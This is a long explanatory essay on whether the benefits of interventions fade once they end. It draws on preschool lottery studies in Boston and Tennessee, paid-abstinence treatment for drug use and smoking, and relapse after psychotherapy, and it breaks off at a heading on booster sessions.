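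A more serious doubt is how much preschool improved college outcomes. The effect on enrollment falls from 8.3 to 5.4 percentage points when students who started late are included, so part of the benefit was that students started sooner. It is unclear whether preschool led to more degrees. By chance, the share of girls was also 6 percentage points higher among lottery winners than losers. Gray-Lobe and colleagues adjusted for this, and the effects are slightly larger without the adjustment. The results for high school graduation and the SAT are less certain than those for college because they come from state school records, which were somewhat more likely to include winners than losers.

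The Boston study also compares the city's public preschools with a mix of other preschools and no preschool. Gray-Lobe and colleagues estimate from citywide changes in enrolment that about 62 per cent of the children who filled new places would otherwise have gone to Head Start or a private preschool. This estimate depends on the strong assumption that nothing else was changing enrolment at the same time.

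### Tennessee's reversal

Tennessee's state programme serves more than 18,000 four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites with too many applicants allocated their places at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 applicants through sixth grade, of whom 1,852 were offered a place and 1,138 were put on a waiting list.

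At the end of preschool the treated children were well ahead, especially in early literacy. Most of that lead was gone by the end of kindergarten. By third grade the children who had been offered a place were behind, and by sixth grade further behind.

| Effect of an offer in Tennessee (standard deviations) | Third grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.12 | −0.18 |
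| Science | −0.10 | −0.13 |

All of these estimates except the one for third-grade reading are statistically significant. They also understate the effect of attending, because about 87 per cent of the children with offers attended, but so did 34 per cent of those on the waiting list. Dividing by the difference between these two rates, as in Boston, nearly doubles the estimates, and the sixth-grade effect in mathematics becomes −0.33.

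The pattern was similar for behaviour. By sixth grade, 23.1 per cent of the children offered a place had a recorded violation of school rules, compared with 18.5 per cent of the others. The children offered a place were also more likely to be in special education (11.7 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent), but no more likely to have repeated a grade.

Catch-up cannot explain this, because it would only bring the two groups level. The programme met nine of the ten quality standards that a national research institute then recommended, and its early gains compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. That makes poor quality a less likely explanation, although the standards may miss what matters. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, blamed too much group instruction and rigid control of behaviour, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue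 to trail peers*. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

The comparison group may also explain the negative effect. Durkin and colleagues interviewed the parents of 306 children who did not attend. Of these, 63 per cent were at home with a parent, relative or other carer, 13 per cent went to Head Start and 16 per cent to private childcare, and most of the rest combined the last two. If other preschools had given untreated children the same benefits, the effect would have been close to zero. It would have been negative only if the alternatives were better for the children in the long run. Most of those alternatives were home care, so either home care was better for many of these children than it appears, or something about the programme did harm. The interviews cover only a minority of the non-attenders, from families who had agreed to take part, so it is uncertain what care the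 others received.

Some of the other results are less robust than the test-score results. Most of the preschool classrooms were in elementary schools, which gave staff an extra year to identify children for special education, and children tend to keep that status once they have it. The differences in special education and serious offences also lost statistical significance when the researchers filled in missing records with estimates, while the test-score results barely changed.

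The early gains were measured in a subsample of 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing, and in the first year only about a quarter of parents agreed. The same subsample was also behind in sixth grade, by between 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, so the reversal does not appear to come from comparing different children at different ages.

The Tennessee results may not be unusual. Education Research Report's *Does universal preschool lead to better academic outcomes?* (2025) describes a lottery study from a large school district near Atlanta. Children who won places started kindergarten better prepared in reading and mathematics. The gains tended to fade within the year, and some negative effects appeared by fourth grade.

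### Whether a vanished test-score effect means a vanished programme

If a programme's effects have completely disappeared, the treated and control groups should differ only by chance from then on. But in Boston, more of the treated children started college on time, and in Tennessee, the treated children lost their early lead and then fell behind the control group. Perry also suggests a later difference, though its data are much weaker. A vanished test-score effect is therefore poor evidence that a programme has stopped mattering, and no evidence that its later effects will be good.

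In Boston, the effect on test scores may not have vanished. Converting the effect on college enrolment to standard deviations makes the two comparable. A yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.50 when 46 per cent start college on time. The 8.3-point increase in on-time enrolment is therefore about 0.17 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.28. The plausible range for mathematics scores is −0.11 to 0.12. These ranges overlap, and a modest, lasting benefit of around 0.1 standard deviations on both outcomes would fit the data. Hart and colleagues warn more generally that a small effect can seem to disappear and return if it misses statistical significance on tests but reaches it in adulthood, even when little has changed.

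They looked for the pattern in a pooled analysis of 25 American studies of programmes ranging from home visits by nurses to drug-use prevention in middle school. The sample includes Perry but not Boston or Tennessee. Each study measured children's skills at the end of treatment and the same people's outcomes after age 18 or the end of high school, about 14 years later on average.

The average effect was 0.14 at the end of treatment, 0.07 after 6 to 12 months, 0.06 after one to two years and 0.04 in adulthood. Adult effects were about as large as those that remained after the early fading, so effects did not disappear and then return. Most programmes had positive average effects in adulthood, but several were close to zero and some were negative. Hart and colleagues estimate that the true effects of programmes like these mostly lie between 0.00 and 0.09.

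An effect of 0.04 corresponds to two or three extra people in every hundred enrolling in college. That could be worth paying for if the programme is cheap, but it is far below what Perry's reputation would suggest. The 0.04 comes from averaging each programme's outcomes first, while analysing every outcome separately gives 0.11.

Early success was a weak guide to adult success. The fitted line was

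adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × end-of-treatment effect

A programme that ended with an effect of 0.10 would have a predicted adult effect of 0.04, and one that ended with 0.40 would have a predicted 0.08. Even this weak relation could be due to chance, and with 29 programmes, one unusual case can change the estimate. Removing Perry lowers the slope from 0.13 to 0.04, while removing an after-school programme called Higher Achievement raises it to 0.21.

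Effects measured one to two years after treatment predicted adult effects much better, with a slope of 0.94, but only 13 programmes had such measurements. Restricting the analysis to outcomes measured the same way at the end of treatment and one to two years later left eight programmes and a slope of 0.71, which is not statistically significant. If the result holds up, a broad set of outcomes measured a year or two after a programme would forecast adult effects better than scores at the end of the programme. It would also partly support the original inference, since a programme whose effects had faded on every outcome by then would probably have little effect in adulthood.

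### What could have carried the effects

Preschool may have changed a skill the tests did not measure. Heckman and colleagues traced most of Perry's long-term effects to reductions in aggressive, antisocial and rule-breaking behaviour. In Boston, preschool improved an index of disciplinary outcomes in high school, such as suspensions and absences, by 0.17 standard deviations, which also offers some support for this explanation.

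But if better self-control at age five had produced Boston's long-run effect, it should have been visible in between, and the same index showed no difference in middle school. Earlier work by Hart's team had found that social-emotional gains fade about as fast as cognitive ones. In the 2025 analysis, early social-emotional effects predicted adult outcomes no better than cognitive effects did, and if anything worse. The unmeasured skill could still be something more specific, but a skill nobody has measured can explain any result. Testing this explanation would require naming the skill in advance and tracking it.

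The foot-in-the-door explanation from the previous section avoids that gap, because children don't need a lasting skill if preschool led them to a better school or a valuable qualification. The SAT results from Boston fit this explanation well. Attending preschool made children more likely to take the test, which many colleges required, but didn't clearly change the average score of those who took it.

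Preschool had no detectable effect on three earlier steps in that chain: whether children repeated a grade, whether they were placed in special education, and how much their later schools raised test scores. Through sixth grade, the share of classmates who would go on to college was about 2 to 6 percentage points higher for treated children. Many of those classmates had attended the same preschools, though, so their success may be a result of preschool and not a separate cause. The opportunity explanation also does not account for what led the treated teenagers to sign up for the SAT.

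Hart and colleagues favour an account that combines skills and opportunities, called the Large Interconnected Network Theory. In this account, a programme slightly improves many skills, relationships and circumstances at once. Each improvement fades, but each also slightly affects the others, so a small overall benefit persists even though no single skill accounts for it. Their simulations produced a curve much like the one in the data. This is encouraging but weak support, because the study was not designed to test the theory and some of the same researchers had proposed it.

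On the most sceptical reading, the famous adult effects are a few lucky results picked from many. Programmes in the 2025 analysis reported 497 adult effects, about 17 each. Hart and colleagues calculate that a typical study, after losing a fifth of its participants, could detect only effects of about 0.21 standard deviations or more. If the true effect is 0.04 standard deviations, the results that reach significance in such a study, which are the ones people remember, will overstate it several times over.

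Selection explains a good deal of Perry's reputation but less of Boston's. Boston's main college outcome is an obvious one to choose, covers nearly everyone in the lottery and is significant at the 1 per cent level. Gray-Lobe and colleagues also compared their estimates with those from well-known studies of Perry, Abecedarian and Head Start. The effects on college attendance averaged 6.4 percentage points, and chance could explain the differences between them.

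That agreement is less reassuring because studies often become well known for their results. One of the Head Start estimates came from David Deming's comparison of siblings. Durkin and colleagues report that the adult benefits shrank when other researchers followed Deming's sample for longer, and that the effects on children who attended Head Start more recently were mostly negative.

The Tennessee study could help separate these interpretations. If preschool's long-run effects come through behaviour, the treated children should be less likely than untreated children to finish high school, since they broke more rules. If school test scores and behaviour are both poor predictors of long-run outcomes, the treated children might do as well or better. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* describes a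 federally funded follow-up that collected the children's graduation records and college entrance scores. The grant ended in June 2025, but the only selected publication listed in its record is the sixth-grade study. The pandemic will also make the results harder to interpret, because these children started high school just before or during it.

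## Paying for abstinence, and what remains when the payments stop

School programmes change many things at once, so when an effect fades it is hard to know which part of the lost support was responsible. Treatment that pays people to stay off drugs is simpler. Patients earn each payment by passing a drug test, and the payments stop on a known date. Clinicians call this contingency management, which Higgins and Petry (1999), in *Contingency Management*, define as systematically rewarding desired behaviour and withholding rewards for undesired behaviour or punishing it.

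Contingency management is used mainly with people addicted to cocaine or methamphetamine, for whom the United States has no approved medication. *Contingency Management Saves Lives* (Coughlin and Lin, 2025) reports that more than 100 trials show it reduces use of these drugs. Almost all researchers in the field agree that it works while the payments last, but they disagree about what happens afterwards.

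### How the payments work

In a typical programme, the patient gives a urine sample two or three times a week and immediately earns a reward if it contains no trace of the drug. The tests have to be frequent because a urine test for cocaine detects only the last few days of use. Programmes for smokers measure carbon monoxide instead. BASIS's *How paying people to quit smoking can work* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which 83 homeless smokers could attend up to 25 visits for this check.

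In voucher programmes, the reward grows with each clean sample in a row. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* gives the figures from a study by Higgins and colleagues, in which the first clean sample earned $2.50 and each one after that earned $1.50 more than the last. With three tests a week, this is what two patients would earn, one clean throughout and one whose tenth sample tests positive:

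| Week | Clean throughout | Tenth sample positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| 2 | $25.50 | $25.50 |
| 3 | $39.00 | $39.00 |
| 4 | $52.50 | $6.50 |
| Total | $129.00 | $83.00 |

The positive sample earns nothing and resets the next voucher to $2.50. The patient loses the $16.00 that the tenth sample would have earned, and every later voucher is $15.00 smaller than it would have been. Over twelve weeks, one slip cuts the most the patient can earn from $1,035 to $629, unless the scheme has some way to win back lost ground. (The published account puts a clean sample at $16.50 by the end of the first month, a little less than these steps produce, so the real steps may have been slightly smaller.)

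The reset makes a long run of abstinence expensive to break, and it seems to help people stay abstinent. The Substance Use Disorders Center of Excellence's *Contingency Management for the Treatment of Stimulant Use Disorders*, a trial-by-trial summary, includes a small experiment in which 18 methamphetamine users all earned vouchers of rising value but only some faced a reset. With the reset, 80 per cent of participants gave clean samples and the average run of abstinence was 6.7 weeks, compared with 38 per cent and 2.8 weeks without it.

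Prize draws are a cheaper way to pay for abstinence. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, each clean sample earns a draw from a bowl, several in a row earn bonus draws, and a positive sample earns none. Prizes are typically worth about $1, $5, $20 or $100. A draw has a 68 per cent chance of winning $1 and a less than 7 per cent chance of winning more, including a 0.4 per cent chance of winning $100, so it is worth at most about $2.40 on average.

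Payments change behaviour because patients must abstain to earn them. NREPP's *Reinforcement-Based Therapeutic Workplace* reviews a twelve-week trial in which some patients earned vouchers for clean samples. Researchers paired each of them with another patient, who received a voucher whenever the first did, whatever the second patient's own test showed. Nine of the patients who had to earn their vouchers (47 per cent) stayed off cocaine for at least seven weeks in a row. Only one patient in the other group managed more than two weeks.

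### Extinction, and reasons abstinence might outlast it

Contingency management grew out of experiments on animals. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it often, and if the food stops, the rat gradually stops pressing. Psychologists call this extinction. If abstinence depends on payments, it should weaken in the same way once they stop.

The patient is in one respect worse off than the rat, because cocaine is itself a strong reward and remains available throughout treatment. The vouchers outweigh that reward without removing it, so when they end, nothing offsets it. A child who leaves a preschool programme faces no comparable pressure, because forgetting vocabulary brings no reward. Fadeout after contingency management therefore reflects both the loss of support and a competing reward that was present all along.

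There are also reasons to expect some abstinence to last after the payments stop. A few months without drugs may help a patient find work, repair a marriage or settle into counselling, all of which bring rewards that don't depend on the clinic. Patients who have longer unbroken runs of abstinence during treatment are also more likely to be abstinent long afterwards. For this reason, Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues (2021) preferred the longest unbroken run to other measures of abstinence when they pooled trials in *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*.

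That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because patients who stay abstinent for a long time may be those who already had less trouble stopping. In the trial with paired patients, those who stayed abstinent for five or more weeks had started with less of cocaine's main breakdown product in their urine. Some of them might have done well later without any vouchers.

Some critics predict that payment may leave people worse off than if nobody had paid them, because people who come to see the money as their reason for abstaining may lose their own reasons. Coughlin and Lin reply that paid patients show at least as much motivation of their own as unpaid ones. The follow-up results described below also weigh against the critics' prediction, since patients who had been paid did not do clearly worse than the others. But few trials have measured motivation itself.

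### The pooled trials

*Prize-based contingency management for the treatment of substance abusers* (Benishek, Dugosh and colleagues, 2014) combined 19 trials that compared prize draws with usual treatment. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations at the end of treatment. In the nine trials that reported results within the next three months, it was 0.33, about 72 per cent as large. In the six trials that reported results at six months, it was −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.10, so no effect was detectable.

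*Follow-up treatment effects of contingency management and motivational interviewing on substance use* (2017) pooled 84 studies to compare payments with motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a patient's own reasons for change. Payments had a statistically significant effect at three months but not at six, while the counselling had one at six months but not at three.

Only weak evidence supports the conclusion that outside rewards work fast and fade while inner motivation builds slowly. As with the adult effects of early programmes, an effect can gain or lose statistical significance while hardly changing. The studies of payments and of counselling also differed too much for a direct statistical comparison, as the authors acknowledge.

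Bolívar and colleagues examined 74 trials with patients who were taking medication for opioid addiction, usually methadone. The payments rewarded abstinence from cocaine, opioids, cigarettes or several drugs at once, and sometimes attendance or taking medication. The effect size for abstinence was 0.58 at the end of treatment. Only seven of the trials had usable results from after the payments stopped, six on drug use and one on medication, and their pooled effect size was 0.02.

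Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021) reported a more favourable result in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*. They pooled 23 trials that had tested urine up to a year after the payments ended, and found that patients who had been paid were still more likely to be abstinent (odds ratio 1.22, plausible range 1.01 to 1.44).

An odds ratio compares two groups' odds, here the share of patients who test clean divided by the share who don't. If 40 per cent of the comparison patients test clean at follow-up, their odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.22 gives odds of 0.81 for the paid patients, which means 45 per cent of them test clean. The plausible range is from just over 40 per cent to 49 per cent. Contingency management would then have left about one extra patient in twenty clean, and possibly almost none.

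The difference is much larger during treatment. If we again assume that 40 per cent of the comparison group is clean, the effect of 0.46 that Benishek and colleagues found means about 61 per cent of the treated group is clean. Even on the favourable estimate, that gain of around 21 percentage points shrinks to around 5 after treatment ends.

### How far the results really disagree

The four analyses seem to contradict one another, since three report no lasting effect at six months or later and one reports a benefit for up to a year. Putting the estimates on one scale removes most of the contradiction. A standard approximation converts an odds ratio into an effect size:

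*d* ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

For an odds ratio of 1.22 this gives 0.20 × 0.55, or 0.11. Here is that result next to the two others that come with a plausible range:

| Analysis | Follow-up | Trials | Effect size | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benishek and colleagues | 6 months | 6 | −0.09 | −0.28 to 0.10 |
| Bolívar and colleagues | Longest available | 7 | 0.02 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Ginley and colleagues | Up to 1 year | 23 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.20 |

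A true effect between 0.01 and 0.10 would fit all three. Ginley and colleagues had more than three times as many trials, so they could detect a small effect that the others would have missed, and they barely detected it.

A single trial is unlikely to detect a difference this small. To have a good chance of distinguishing 45 per cent from 40, researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each group, and most of these trials had fewer than 100 in total. A typical example is a cocaine trial that Higgins and colleagues published in 1995. All the patients received the same intensive therapy, and some also earned vouchers for 24 weeks. At the end of treatment, 80 per cent of the voucher group were abstinent, against 75 per cent of the others. Three months later the figures were 70 and 65, and after another three months they were 65 and 60. A gap of 5 points is about what an odds ratio of 1.22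 would produce, but in this trial it was not statistically significant.

Differences between the trials could explain the remaining disagreement, but the kind of reward alone does not. Benishek and colleagues found no effect at follow-up and included only prize draws, which pay less than many voucher schemes. Bolívar and colleagues also found no effect at follow-up, though they included vouchers too.

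If anything, the comparison treatments make the disagreement harder to explain. Nearly half of those in the analysis by Ginley and colleagues were substantial treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to recognise and handle situations that lead to drug use. Benishek and colleagues compared prize draws with usual treatment. A stronger comparison treatment should shrink the benefit of being paid, but the analysis by Ginley and colleagues, which had the stronger comparisons, is the one that found a benefit.

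Timing probably matters more. Ginley and colleagues combined results from any time up to a year, so their estimate is not specific to the twelve-month mark. Gains often last through the first weeks after payments stop. NREPP, a US register of programmes with research support, lists two voucher trials in which paid patients were still ahead after eight or nine weeks, though one of them compared only patients who had completed treatment. Results like these would raise an average that included them, but a six-month estimate would leave them out.

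Ginley and colleagues also accepted only urine tests as evidence of abstinence. This protects the result from patients who exaggerate, but the tests detect only recent drug use. Someone who used cocaine all spring and stopped a week before the test counts as abstinent.

### Missing samples

When a patient misses a test, researchers can either ignore the gap or assume the patient wasn't abstinent. In prize trials that NREPP reviewed, an unexcused absence counted as breaking a run of abstinence, but an excused one didn't if the samples before and after it were clean.

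How missing samples are counted can create or remove an effect. In an invented example, two groups of 100 patients are due for a test. In the paid group 80 turn up and 40 test negative, and in the unpaid group 60 turn up and 30 test negative. Among those tested, half of each group is negative, so the odds ratio is 1. If every missing sample counts as positive, 40 per cent of the paid group and 30 per cent of the unpaid group are negative, and the odds ratio is 1.56, which is larger than the effect Ginley and colleagues found.

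Something similar may have happened in a trial that Richard Rawson and colleagues published in 2006. They gave 177 stimulant users 16 weeks of payments, cognitive behavioural therapy, or both. During treatment, 60 per cent of patients who received only payments and 69 per cent of those who received both stayed abstinent for three weeks in a row, compared with 34 per cent of those who received only therapy. A week after treatment ended, the groups no longer differed significantly. At that test and two later ones, 67 to 79 per cent of patients in each group gave clean samples.

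Extinction is unlikely to have done all of this in a week, and the high rates in every group don't look like mass relapse. The two measures differ, and they cover different sets of patients. People who received only therapy stayed in treatment for 9 weeks on average, compared with 12 or 13 in the paid groups, so they had fewer chances to record three clean weeks. Payment may have produced part of its apparent effect by keeping people in treatment long enough to be tested. Staying in treatment is valuable, but it is not the same as abstinence, and its contribution to the results could disappear once everyone was invited back for the same follow-up test.

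### What predicts a lasting effect

Ginley and colleagues tested whether 18 features of the trials predicted lasting abstinence, including how large the rewards were, how quickly and how often patients received them, and whether they rose over time. Only the length of treatment did, with longer programmes doing better.

This is a weak lead, because even if none of 18 independent features mattered, there would be a 60 per cent chance of at least one appearing significant by luck. Longer programmes may also differ from shorter ones in other ways, such as better funding or more counselling.

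In *Extended voucher-based reinforcement therapy for long-term drug abstinence*, Carpenedo, Kirby and colleagues randomly assigned 130 methadone patients who used cocaine to 12 or 36 weeks of vouchers. The rationale in the trial's registration, *long term maintenance of drug abstinence*, was that people maintain a new behaviour only if something keeps rewarding it, and that a longer programme gives the behaviour more time to take hold. The researchers predicted that the 36-week group would be abstinent more often at every follow-up.

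Patients did stay abstinent more during the longer programme, but Kirby, Carpenedo and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Randomized clinical trial examining duration of voucher-based reinforcement therapy for cocaine abstinence* that the extra time was not enough by itself to maintain abstinence after the vouchers stopped. They still thought longer payment might help patients who become abstinent early in the programme, by giving them longer unbroken runs of abstinence. That is possible, but the argument again relies on the correlation between long runs and later success.

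Bolívar and colleagues found stronger effects at the end of treatment in trials that let patients earn more per day. NREPP reports a study of patients who had not responded to an earlier voucher programme. When the vouchers were large, 45 per cent of these patients stayed off cocaine for at least four weeks, but only one patient managed more than two weeks when they were small. Yet the size of the rewards did not predict how patients fared after the rewards ended. We would expect this from extinction, because a bigger reward can outweigh the drug more reliably only while the patient receives it.

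Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Prizes for abstinence [contingency management] work ... at first* (2016) also links therapy alongside the payments to more lasting benefits, but the trials conflict. In the 2006 trial, patients who had both therapy and payments did no better at follow-up than those who had only one of them. In a trial with 206 homeless cocaine users, everyone received abstinence-based rewards for 24 weeks and half also attended a day programme. The longest run of abstinence during treatment was about the same, at 13 weeks with the day programme and 11 without. Over the full year, which included a long period after treatment, it was 19 weeks against 14, a significant difference.

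### The therapeutic workplace

The trials so far paid patients for a few months, often while they were still struggling to stop. To test whether abstinence can become self-sustaining, that is arguably too short a time and the wrong group of patients. A trial of a "therapeutic workplace" at Johns Hopkins University addresses much of this objection. Patients were paid to do data entry, and each day they had to provide a clean urine sample before they could work.

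*Program Overview*, a summary of the therapeutic-workplace studies, describes the experiment that Anthony DeFulio, Kenneth Silverman and colleagues reported in 2009. They recruited 128 unemployed people who kept using cocaine while on methadone treatment. For six months everyone received job training. Access and pay depended at first on abstinence from cocaine, and later on abstinence from opiates and other drugs as well. Only 51 participants met the requirements to continue, which were to be abstinent at least 80 per cent of the time, attend at least half the time and reach a basic level of skill.

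The researchers then hired these 51 people for a year and split them at random. For 27 of them, keeping the job still depended on clean samples, while the other 24 could work whatever their tests showed.

| Cocaine-negative samples | Condition kept for the year | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|
| During the year of employment | 82.7% | 54.2% |
| During the year afterwards | 44.2% | 50.0% |

These figures come from DeFulio and Silverman's follow-up, *Employment-based abstinence reinforcement as a maintenance intervention* (2011). The condition made a large difference while it was in force, but the difference disappeared after it ended. The small gap in the opposite direction is well within what chance would produce.

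The gap closed because the rate in the group that had kept the condition almost halved from one year to the next, while the comparison group's rate barely changed.

The design also includes a second withdrawal. The comparison group had also had to stay clean to earn its pay for six months before the researchers dropped the condition. Soon afterwards, 46 per cent of its members relapsed to regular cocaine use, against 18.5 per cent of those who kept the condition. The other group had the condition for about 18 months, yet in the year after losing it, these patients gave no more clean samples than the comparison group, which had lost it a year earlier. The extra year of rewarded abstinence apparently had no lasting effect. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer treatment protects patients from relapse, especially since these patients had already shown that they could stay off cocaine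 most of the time.

The trial cannot show whether the programme as a whole left any benefit. People in the comparison group had been using cocaine persistently when they enrolled, yet about half their samples remained clean throughout. That could be a lasting effect of the first six months, or it could be because the researchers selected the 51 most successful participants out of 128. A group that never entered the workplace would have helped settle this, but the researchers had dropped their planned usual-care group. The trial also had very few participants, so it could easily have missed a true difference of 20 points in either direction in the follow-up year.

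A later trial included the missing comparison. In *Abstinence-contingent wage supplements to promote drug abstinence and employment*, researchers randomly assigned 91 unemployed people on opioid treatment to usual care or a wage-supplement scheme. Both groups could see an employment specialist for a year. The scheme also paid people for attending those meetings and supplemented their wages once they found an ordinary job, but they had to give drug-free samples to receive the full amount. During that year, they were more often abstinent, employed and out of poverty than the usual-care group. The following year, they did no better on any of the three measures.

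An ordinary job might take over from the payments, because it brings a wage, a routine and a reason to stay sober. Many of these patients had such a job but stopped working when the supplement ended, so the new source of reward did not last long enough to sustain them. In the terms of the preschool studies, the payments had a foot-in-the-door effect that did not last.

### Smoking

The best evidence that payments can have lasting effects comes from research on smoking. *Incentives for smoking cessation* (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review for Cochrane, covered 48 randomised trials in a general mix of smokers. At the last follow-up, at least six months after the start, 108 in every 1,000 people offered rewards had stopped smoking, compared with 71 of those not offered them.

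Seven trials were still paying people at that point, so including them would undermine the result as a test of fadeout. Notley and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation without them. In the remaining 32 trials, which included 15,082 people, the proportion who quit was still 46 per cent higher with rewards than without, with a plausible range from 23 to 73 per cent. Rewards also helped pregnant smokers. About 13 in 100 of those offered rewards had stopped by the last follow-up, compared with 6 in 100 without rewards. In some trials, that follow-up came 48 weeks after the birth.

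The contrast with illicit drugs is partly due to sample size. With more than 15,000 participants, researchers can detect a difference of three or four people in a hundred, which no trial of cocaine treatment could. The effect also seems larger. The odds ratio for smoking was 1.57, against 1.22 for the drugs in the analysis by Ginley and colleagues, and the plausible ranges barely overlap. Nobody has established why. Most smokers in these trials were not also in treatment for addiction to other drugs, and their lives may have offered more that made quitting worthwhile. In one trial of 70 homeless smokers, included in *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates*, payments lengthened abstinence at first, but six months after they ended, the paid group was no more likely to be abstinent than the group given standard care.

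The Cochrane result also shows only that some benefit remains, with little indication of how much was lost before the final follow-up. A programme that helped 25 people in 100 to stop while it was paying them, and 11 in 100 a year later, could have the same final figures as one that helped 11 to stop, none of whom relapsed.

As with other drugs, larger rewards did not produce more lasting results. Total rewards ranged from $45 to $1,185, excluding schemes in which smokers won back their own deposits, and Notley and colleagues found no relation between the amount and the share of smokers who had stopped. They warn that such comparisons are crude, since $50 is worth more to some people than to others.

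### The case for paying anyway, and for not stopping

Advocates of contingency management sometimes claim more lasting benefit than these results support. Coughlin and Lin, for example, call it a myth that the effects don't last. They cite the analysis by Ginley and colleagues, but the lasting benefit in that analysis was small.

Their stronger argument is that someone who avoids a fatal overdose during three months of payments is still alive when the payments stop, even if the drug use then resumes. In a study of American veterans addicted to stimulants, those who received contingency management were 41 per cent less likely to die in the year after starting treatment than similar patients who did not. The study was not randomised, however, and patients able to attend a clinic twice a week may be less likely to die for other reasons, and matching patients on medical records may not fully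 account for these.

How long the benefit lasts also affects whether the treatment is worth its cost. *Rewarding recovery* describes three versions of an economic model of payments for methamphetamine users. In the main version patients followed the usual course after treatment, in a pessimistic one they all returned to the drug immediately, and in an optimistic one the benefit lasted longer than usual. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2026) reports a model in which a 12-week programme, paying at most $750 per patient in line with US guidelines, gained each person the equivalent of 0.70 years in full health. Coughlin and Lin cite a benchmark of about $128 a week for a medium to large effect, or about $1,536 over 12 weeks.

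DeFulio and Silverman instead argued from their results that if patients relapse when the abstinence requirement ends, it could stay in place indefinitely, ideally as part of ordinary jobs. Many employers already test for drugs, so this is less strange than giving someone vouchers for life. It would turn a short treatment into continuing support, as extra therapy sessions do after a course of psychotherapy.

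Some evidence suggests that such support keeps working. In a small trial with pregnant women and new mothers who used heroin and cocaine, researchers compared usual care with usual care plus a therapeutic workplace. Between 18 and 36 months after joining, the workplace group gave opiate-free samples 60 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent in usual care. Sixteen of the 20 women in the workplace group gave cocaine-free samples for at least two months of that period, compared with eight of 20 in usual care.

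## Booster sessions after psychotherapy

A course of psychotherapy usually lasts a few months, but some therapists ask patients to return occasionally afterward for booster sessions. These continue the support at a reduced level, much as DeFulio and Silverman wanted employers to keep requiring clean drug tests. Boosters are useful only if the gains from therapy would otherwise fade, and they are much more useful if they reduce the fading than if they only delay it.

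Most of the research is on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for anxiety and depression. Patients in CBT learn to test the beliefs and change the habits that keep their problem going. For example, someone who fears crowds might practise going into busy shops. Cognitive therapy is closely related but concentrates on the beliefs.

### How long the gains last without boosters

For anxiety, the gains appear to last. *Enduring effects of psychological treatments for anxiety disorders* (Bandelow, Sagebiel and colleagues, 2018) pooled 93 randomised trials of treatments for panic disorder, social anxiety and generalised anxiety. Patients who had psychotherapy kept their gains for up to 24 months after it ended, and those who had CBT improved a little further.

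Many clinicians believe that drugs are different, and that patients relapse soon after they stop taking them. In this analysis they did not. Patients in the 16 medication groups stayed about as well as they had been when treatment stopped, and did not differ significantly from the psychotherapy patients. Even patients who had received a placebo, either a dummy pill or supportive conversation without any specific technique, did not get worse, although their results were poorer than those of the CBT patients. (Bandelow has sat on speakers' or advisory boards for several drug companies, which is worth knowing when a result is this kind to drugs.)

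If even the gains from a dummy pill last two years, something other than treatment is probably helping. Bandelow and colleagues suggest that some patients recover on their own, and that others enter a trial when their symptoms are unusually bad and then improve through regression to the mean. Either process would preserve a group's average improvement after treatment ended, whatever the treatment was.

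The analysis also used a kind of effect size that cannot detect fadeout. Most trials of therapy for anxiety compare it with a waiting list, and the people on the list get treatment themselves before the follow-up, so there is no untreated group left to compare. Bandelow and colleagues therefore compared patients with their own earlier scores:

pre–post effect = (average before treatment − average afterwards) / standard deviation before treatment

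Suppose treated patients have an average anxiety score of 25 before therapy, 13 at the end and 13 a year later. With a standard deviation of 8, the pre–post effect is 1.5 on both dates. If similar people without treatment would have gone from 25 to 21 and then to 17, the benefit of treatment has halved, from 8 points to 4, because the untreated people were catching up, even though the pre–post effect has not changed.

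Some of the stability comes from how the researchers filled gaps in the data. If a trial's last test was at six months, they carried that result forward to the later dates, which may make the effect look more stable than it was. Patients who felt their symptoms returning could also start another treatment during the follow-up, which researchers can rarely prevent.

Many patients can relapse even when the average stays stable. Bandelow and colleagues cite an analysis of eight CBT trials in which 48 per cent of patients still had symptoms 2 to 14 years later. They also cite trials in which between 8 and 56 per cent of patients who had done well on a drug relapsed after being randomly switched to a placebo.

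Relapse is easier to see in depression, which tends to come in episodes. "Relapse" here covers both the return of the same episode and the start of a new one, strictly called a recurrence, because most studies do not separate them. *Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression* (2007) pooled 28 studies with 1,880 adults. Among patients who had responded to cognitive or cognitive behavioural therapy, 29 per cent relapsed within a year of stopping and 54 per cent within two years. A pilot study by Jarrett, Basco and colleagues, reported in *Is there a role for continuation phase cognitive therapy for depressed outpatients?*, found higher rates of 50 per cent within a year and 74 per cent within two.

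These rates are high, but they may be lower than those for patients who stop taking antidepressants. In the trial reported in *Prevention of relapse following cognitive therapy vs medications* (2005), 30.8 per cent of patients who stopped cognitive therapy relapsed within a year, compared with 76.2 per cent of those whose medication the researchers replaced with a placebo. But each group included only people who had responded to their own treatment, and those who respond to therapy may differ from those who respond to a drug. Results from other trials are mixed. *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* reviews seven trials that followed patients after treatment. Two found much less relapse after therapy (19 per cent against 52, and 21 against 50), and the other five found no significant difference.

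So boosters could do a lot to help people who have recovered from depression. They could do less for people treated for anxiety, who on average keep their gains without them.

### What happens in a booster session, and why it might help

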